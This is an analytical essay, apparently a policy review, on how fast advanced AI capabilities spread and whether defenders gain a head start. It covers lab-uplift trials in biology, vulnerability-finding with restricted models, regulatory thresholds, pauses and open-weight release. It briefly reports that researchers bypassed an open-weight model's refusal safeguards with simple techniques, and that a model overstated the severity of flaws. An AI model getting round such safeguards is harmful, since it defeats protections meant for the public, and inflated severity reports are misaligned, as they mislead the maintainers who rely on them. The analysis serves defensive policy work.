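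Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group made more partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI found it less helpful by the eighth week than they had in the second, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

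The beginners may have failed because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better models won't help them much. Or they may have failed because the models of 2025 gave bad advice.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the rest had failed at the physical lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials with a suitable method, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was 41%,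 not 21%.

The 29 may have been unusually able, in which case 41% is too high for beginners in general. Still, much of the failure came from mistakes that a better model could prevent, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of them. These models also handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could well produce a different result.

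Smaller or narrower studies are consistent with this interpretation. A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done such work also found no significant benefit. The UK's AISI found that with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI checked the protocols in a laboratory, but writing a protocol is a different skill from carrying it out.

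The effect is much larger on purely computer-based work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full capabilities. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

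### Skill, materials and DNA orders

Researchers disagree about how long laboratory skill will remain a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Basic techniques take days with a teacher and weeks without one, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic skills are common. Jia and colleagues, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, think that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers being inexperienced.

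The trial by Hong and colleagues counts against this argument. Its participants had eight weeks, a good laboratory and every material they needed, but more than nine in ten failed. Jia and colleagues could reply that bad advice caused many of the failures, or that a determined person would practise for longer. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that an attacker needs months of access to a laboratory, which gives others time to notice.

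Automation could lower the barrier without anyone learning new skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when it broke down, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work there. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* offers a more modest sign of progress. On its 100 tasks in reading raw laboratory data, GPT-6 Astra improved on an earlier model but still had weaknesses.

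Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether a customer got advice from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook, so the spread of general-purpose models doesn't directly weaken it, but it does depend on companies carrying it out. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, argues that DNA screening and the US government's rules for risky research have gaps.

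Gounder was responding to five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily, which it couldn't have done if the scientists had used a downloaded model. The novice trials leave out experts like these scientists, who need the least help because they already have the skill and perhaps the materials. They may lack only a piece of advice that a specialised or general-purpose model can supply.

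Because of these barriers, the lag in capability doesn't predict when harm will occur. An open-weight model may be eight months behind GPT-5, but the timing of an attack would depend on when someone with a motive also had the skill, the materials and the luck not to get caught. Many people will lack at least one of these for years, whatever models they have.

That is reassuring about the absolute risk but less so about how AI changes it. Suppose someone's plan has a 20% chance of being sound, and a sound plan has a 1% chance of getting past the other barriers. The overall chance of success is then 0.2%. If better advice raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%, which is four times as high, though the other barriers still keep it low.

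### Why better models may help defenders less

Defenders in cyber security can fix a flaw for everyone with a software update, but biology has no equivalent. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They think biotechnology may strongly favour attackers, so a capability lead of several months could help defenders little.

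Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Nearly all the time in between went on testing and manufacturing. A better model could shorten the design stage, but that was already the fastest part.

The contrary view is that defenders can use AI for much more than designing cures. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI is changing public health work and outbreak monitoring. If AI helps health authorities spot an outbreak a week earlier, they can respond while there are far fewer cases. Protections such as cleaner indoor air and good masks also work even when no one knows in advance which disease is coming.

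Defenders also have the advantage of working openly. They can hire experienced staff, order materials without hiding their purpose and get fuller access to restricted models than a stranger could. But early warning and clean air depend more on public spending than on model quality, and most of that work would be just as useful if the leading developers had no lead.

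## Using the time before a capability spreads

A few months' lead protects people only if somebody uses it to make attacks harder. In software, that mostly means fixing flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. The main attempt so far is Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and enough figures are public to judge parts of it.

### When a better model protects against a weaker one

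Defenders can lose ground as models improve, even if they always have the same model as the attackers. Take a program with 100 flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability a, and defenders find and repair each one with probability d. If the two are independent, the expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × a × (1 − d)

Suppose defenders repair everything they find, so a and d are equal. A model that finds 10% of the flaws leaves attackers with 9 they can use. One that finds half leaves 25, one that finds 90% leaves 9 again, and one that finds 99% leaves 1. Better models therefore help attackers first and defenders later. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) describes this pattern for conflicts in which both sides keep investing more.

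A lead helps defenders through the dangerous period when models can find only some of the flaws in software. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the two sides' models find them independently. If the attackers' model finds half and the defenders' model finds 90%, attackers have 5 usable flaws, compared with 25 if both models find half. The true number may be lower still, since a weaker model mostly finds the easier flaws, which a stronger model probably finds too. Pilz and colleagues similarly suggest that leading developers could use their best models to protect against weaker ones.

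But d counts only the flaws that defenders both find and repair. If they find 90% of the flaws and repair only a tenth of those, d is 9%, and attackers with the weaker model still have about 45 flaws to use. A repair doesn't protect users who haven't installed it, and publishing it can help attackers learn where the flaw was, as Ament and colleagues found with Firefox.

The calculation assumes a fixed number of flaws, which may be wrong. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos offered the optimistic view that if models are only one step past human ability, there is a "huge but finite pool of flaws" to find and fix. But if each new model reveals flaws that the last one couldn't find, defenders have to start again with every release. Mozilla's experience gives some support to this second possibility. Anthropic's *Project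 Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. One such jump isn't enough to predict whether the next model will find as many again.

A better model may not help defenders much in biology, even if they get it long before attackers do, because the most useful defences there are measures such as screening DNA orders.

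### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She proposes that society use this time to prepare for a world in which the capability is common. She argues that if reaching a given capability takes less computing power every year, a government that wants to stop its spread has to control ever cheaper hardware and watch ever more people. The buffer still exists, because being the first to reach a capability is expensive.

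This is close to what Heim and Pilz call the critical period, but Toner presents it as an alternative to trying to stop the spread. A Lawfare article similarly calls the attempt to keep hacking models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans, and more into securing their own systems and those of private companies.

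Some capabilities may be too dangerous to adapt to. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers, or models that nobody can control, and to prepare ways to restrict their spread. A six-month buffer is too short if the defence takes ten years to develop. Restriction can also help adaptation, since better security against theft may lengthen the buffer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much intrusion a longer buffer justifies, which depends on the capability.

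In practice, nobody knows how long the buffer will last until it ends. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, the weights of GLM-5.3 were public. GLM-5.3 is slightly weaker and comes from a single company, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but a hospital that had planned on six months would have been too late. Estimates of the gap between leading developers can be just as far off. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* mentions reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview in April.

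### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with about 50 partners. According to CFR, they included Amazon, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia, but not Anthropic's rival OpenAI. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October, it merged the project with another access programme and created three tiers, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

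By 22 May the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity, most of them in the partners' own software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

The number of these flaws that the partners repaired before GLM-5.3 appeared is unknown, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it. Mozilla's 271 repairs show that at least some partners moved fast. Anthropic also reports that Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

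More is known about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned it separately and publishes a running count on a dashboard. The table combines figures from three dates. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the September figures from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the most recent from the latest version of the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

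| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,550 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 420 flaws by the September count, the closest count to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. That was one in six of the flaws reported to them and fewer than one in sixty of those the models had flagged.

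Sending maintainers more reports doesn't seem to produce many more repairs. Maintainers patched a little under 100 flaws a month from May to September and a little over 100 a month after that, although the number of reports doubled in the second period. At that rate, the reports still open in November would take more than three years to clear, though some will never need a patch because they are false alarms or concern code that attackers can't reach.

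By contrast, business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in the three weeks after its launch. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, so having staff and authority over the code apparently mattered more for them than having the most capable model.

The low number of patches has drawn criticism since May. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic had a reasonable answer then, because the software industry normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. That answer is weaker now. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September.

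That count is too low. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains, Anthropic's detailed ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", but maintainers have released patches for 629. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post with an advertisement. But VulnCheck is right that the work has fallen on maintainers. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, curl rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can also read them.

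Anthropic's models also overstated how severe the flaws were. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, according to Garrity. The partners' total of 10,000 may be similarly inflated, though nobody outside the project can check.

Defenders seem to have had a head start, but not exclusive knowledge of the flaws. By November the ledger listed about 1,650 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates, which VulnCheck takes to mean that somebody else had found the same flaw. If other researchers were finding so many of these flaws within months, some attackers may have been too. Yet of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have used. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger, but attacks would also be rare if the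 project had succeeded and defenders had repaired the flaws first.

Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, confirms each flaw and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic calls human checking its main bottleneck, and says it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that verifies and prioritises flaws found with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

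### The chance of a head start

Commey gives a formula for when a defender-first window works. Selected defenders get the model immediately but are protected only once they have deployed a defence, which they do at a rate of μ a year. Adversaries gain a substitute at a rate of λ a year, and the developer releases the model to everyone at time τ. The window works only if defenders deploy the defence before adversaries gain a substitute and before the general release.

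The chance that a defender finishes in a short interval around time t is μ × e^(−μt) × dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if the window never closes. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. In the table, λ is 2 per year, so adversaries need six months on average.

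| Defenders' average time to deploy | Two-week window | Six-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 14% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 7% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 4% | 26% | 32% | 33% |

With a six-month window, defenders who need three months have a 63% chance of a head start, and those who need a year have a 26% chance. Doubling the window to a year raises the slower group's chance only to 32%, while doubling the group's speed raises it to 43%. A developer that wants to help slow defenders should therefore pay for engineers before it postpones the release. In Commey's own extreme case, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then gives defenders an 11% chance of a head start, and a longer window would not noticeably raise it.

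Glasswing included both kinds of defender. A company with its own security team may well repair a flaw within weeks, so five months was a useful head start. A volunteer project with hundreds of reports waiting is in the situation described in the bottom row, or a worse one. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws that have already been patched.

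The formula describes one representative defender with access, but most organisations had no access. Glasswing had about 200 partners after June, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools. Some organisations without access still benefit, because a fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, but a hospital with a badly configured network has to fix it itself.

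Some defences help even when an attacker uses a flaw that nobody else knows about. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second login step and thorough logs, which make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice. A hospital can start on these without access to a restricted model.

The formula also treats defenders and adversaries as independent. But defenders' work may raise λ, because announcements and published repairs give adversaries hints. If so, the real chance of a head start is lower than the formula gives.

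### Whom restriction delays

Keeping a model restricted can leave some defenders worse off than the adversaries it targets. An intelligence service has several other routes to a comparable model, while a small hospital may have to wait. Commey measures this by the time each group spends with the capability, counting later years for less. If a group gains a substitute at rate λ and the yearly discount rate is ρ, its discounted time with the capability is

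A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This rises with λ, so restriction favours adversaries over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, with a discount rate of 0.35. At these rates, the adversaries gain about 0.18 discounted years, or a little over two months.

Commey rejects the conclusion that the developer should publish, with good reason, because in the model opportunistic attackers, such as small gangs, gain the most from release. Release helps a group only if it would still lack a substitute, and the chance of that after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that chance is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for ordinary defenders, a comparison that favours release. But it is nearly 100% for opportunistic attackers, whose λ is close to zero.

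Even though adversaries would have found a substitute sooner than defenders, they can still gain more from a model's release if it is several times as useful to them. Releasing a model too early is also harder to correct than waiting too long, because the developer can't take it back.

Commey compared four policies in a larger simulation. With the baseline values, a defender-first window did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Permanent restriction ranked third and release with minimal safeguards ranked last. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. Permanent restriction, for example, was best in 32.3% of cases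 with a wider range of values and in 7.7% with a narrower range.

The simulation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than as advice. Nobody has good estimates of how fast particular adversaries find substitutes or how fast defenders use their access to protect systems. A developer that says it is giving defenders time could at least publish how many systems have been repaired.

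### Oversight of the largest developers

If the largest developers reach dangerous capabilities first, governments can learn about most of them by watching a few companies. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring these companies to test large models for dangerous capabilities, assess the risk of their spread and share what they find. They add that this oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

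Lawmakers have picked out these companies by compute, by revenue or by both:

- The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the line.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
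- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, draws the same revenue line and allows 72 hours for such reports.

A compute threshold works well for first discovery. The developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, so a regulator can act before anyone knows what the model can do. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 was above both thresholds, while GPT-5 was above the European one but below California's. (OpenAI's other training runs and its revenue can still bring the company under the Californian law.)

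The same threshold misses later models that match earlier ones, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10^25 operations after about 21 months. If they improve tenfold a year, that falls to about 10 months. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 even sooner, in under six months, with a training run below the European threshold.

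Legislators could lower the training-compute threshold each year, but it would soon cover hundreds of models that are harmless in most respects, and eventually those of university laboratories. No such threshold can cover people who download a finished model, because they do no training, and people who retrain one rarely use enough compute to cross it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

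Revenue thresholds spare small companies the paperwork but leave a similar gap. The strictest duties in California and New York apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was above $200 million in May. Unless that has grown very fast since, Moonshot could publish a model as capable as the best one available in June without coming under those duties.

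A threshold based on capability would match the danger better, but someone has to test a model before the rule can apply. Commey adds that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if a substitute for one is already free to download and no substitute exists for the other.

Reporting rules help defenders most when the reports come early. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, but SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries could reveal a capability in the months between a model's completion and its release, when outsiders otherwise learn the least. However, they don't have to include enough detail for defenders to fix anything, and a state office can't warn everyone who might be affected, such as every hospital in Europe.

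### Pauses

A pause by the leaders alone delays new capabilities but not the spread of old ones. In the invented example of capabilities X and Y, the second actor reaches X after 2.66 years whatever the leader does, as long as the second actor trains independently. If the leader stops just before reaching Y and waits a year, it reaches Y after 3.5 years instead of 2.5, while the second actor still reaches Y after 4.16 years. Defenders then have an extra year before anyone has Y, but only 8 months, instead of 20, between the leader reaching it and the second actor reaching it.

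That can be a good trade if defenders can prepare for Y without seeing it, for example by clearing the backlog of flaws that maintainers have already received. It is a bad one if they need the leader's model to build their defences. (A pause would also slow followers who distil the leaders' models, so the lag might shrink less than this.)

A pause lengthens the buffer only if it also binds the followers, which makes coordination much harder. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer announced that it would. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, so they would probably want a government's permission. Commey recalls that OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing or registration for the most capable models,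 and warned that such rules would need international coordination to hold.

A government can stop the use of a hosted model more easily than the use of a model people have downloaded. In 2026, according to Anthropic, the US government used export controls to order a halt to all use of two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No comparable order could have switched off the copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

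Narrower pauses may be more practical than a halt to all training because they are easier to agree on and check. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly asked two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to halt their research on one subject, cryptography. But other developers' models may find the same cryptographic weaknesses during such a pause.

### Restraint by open-weight developers

Companies that publish weights can also give defenders access first. Axios reports that during the two weeks when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, it gave only selected security partners access, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to refuse malicious tasks. They quote an observer who saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing such risks.

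The delay was a real concession for a company that competes on openness, but two weeks achieves little by itself. In the table above, a two-week window gives even fast defenders only a 14% chance of a head start. The software industry allows 90 days to repair a single flaw, and Z.ai had found more than 2,400. The delay may have done more to help Z.ai test the model than to help anyone else prepare.

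The safeguards also performed poorly. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Commey argues that removable safeguards can still be worthwhile if they deter casual users. But safeguards only deter casual users if they take some effort to remove, and these apparently took little.

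Moonshot instead limited what its model learned by removing hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% rather than 90.5% on Moonshot's own test, which doubled its failure rate. This kind of safeguard is harder to undo than a refusal, because a user has to teach the model the missing skill. But a determined user could do that, and Z.ai has already shown that models can learn to hack by practicing on hacking tasks.

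Kimi K3.1 Pro also kept much of its hacking skill after the removal, since it still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's December tests. Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general skill at programming and long tasks, which no developer wants to remove. Moonshot may have delayed the spread of somewhat stronger hacking ability by a few months, while also withholding it from defenders who would have used it.

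Both companies acted voluntarily, and a competitor can undo their restraint by publishing an equally capable model without similar restraint. Restraint is still useful. If the developers of the best open-weight models each waited three months and used the time to get flaws repaired, the defenders with the least access would gain more than they did from Z.ai's two weeks.

### The case for open release

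Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Glasswing's record supports much of this argument. Anthropic, which has its own commercial interests, chose the project's 200 or so partners, and most were important organisations. A volunteer maintainer in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve couldn't join, even if millions of people used the maintainer's code.

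Maintainers also know things that a central team doesn't, such as which parts of a program attackers can reach and which repairs will break something else. If many more maintainers could run a strong model on their own code, they might not need to wait for a central team's reports. The companies that patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks could already do this, although they also had paid staff.

GLM-5.3's mix of capabilities was fairly favourable to defenders. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It was much further behind at building exploits. Anyone who downloaded it got a tool that was close to the best available for finding flaws but weaker for attacking. However, Z.ai reported the scores itself, and most defenders are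 no longer limited by their ability to find flaws.

The owner of a downloaded model can also use it on confidential code and on real attack commands that a provider's model might refuse to process. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, but a security team that relies on a hosted one can lose access to it, as when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5.

Developers of closed models have reasons to overstate the danger. Commey points out that restriction protects their subscription income and control over customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's release within days by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. The warning may be right, but OpenAI sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

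The case for eventually releasing models that can build exploits looks strong, because defenders outside the selected group need them and sophisticated adversaries will have them before long anyway. The case for immediate release looks much weaker. If Mythos Preview had been released openly in April 2026, every opportunistic attacker would have had access on the day that maintainers received the first of several thousand reports, and maintainers were repairing about a hundred flaws a month. The argument for release gets stronger as that backlog shrinks. It does not apply to biological weapons, because thousands of extra users can't fix human vulnerability to disease as they can fix software.
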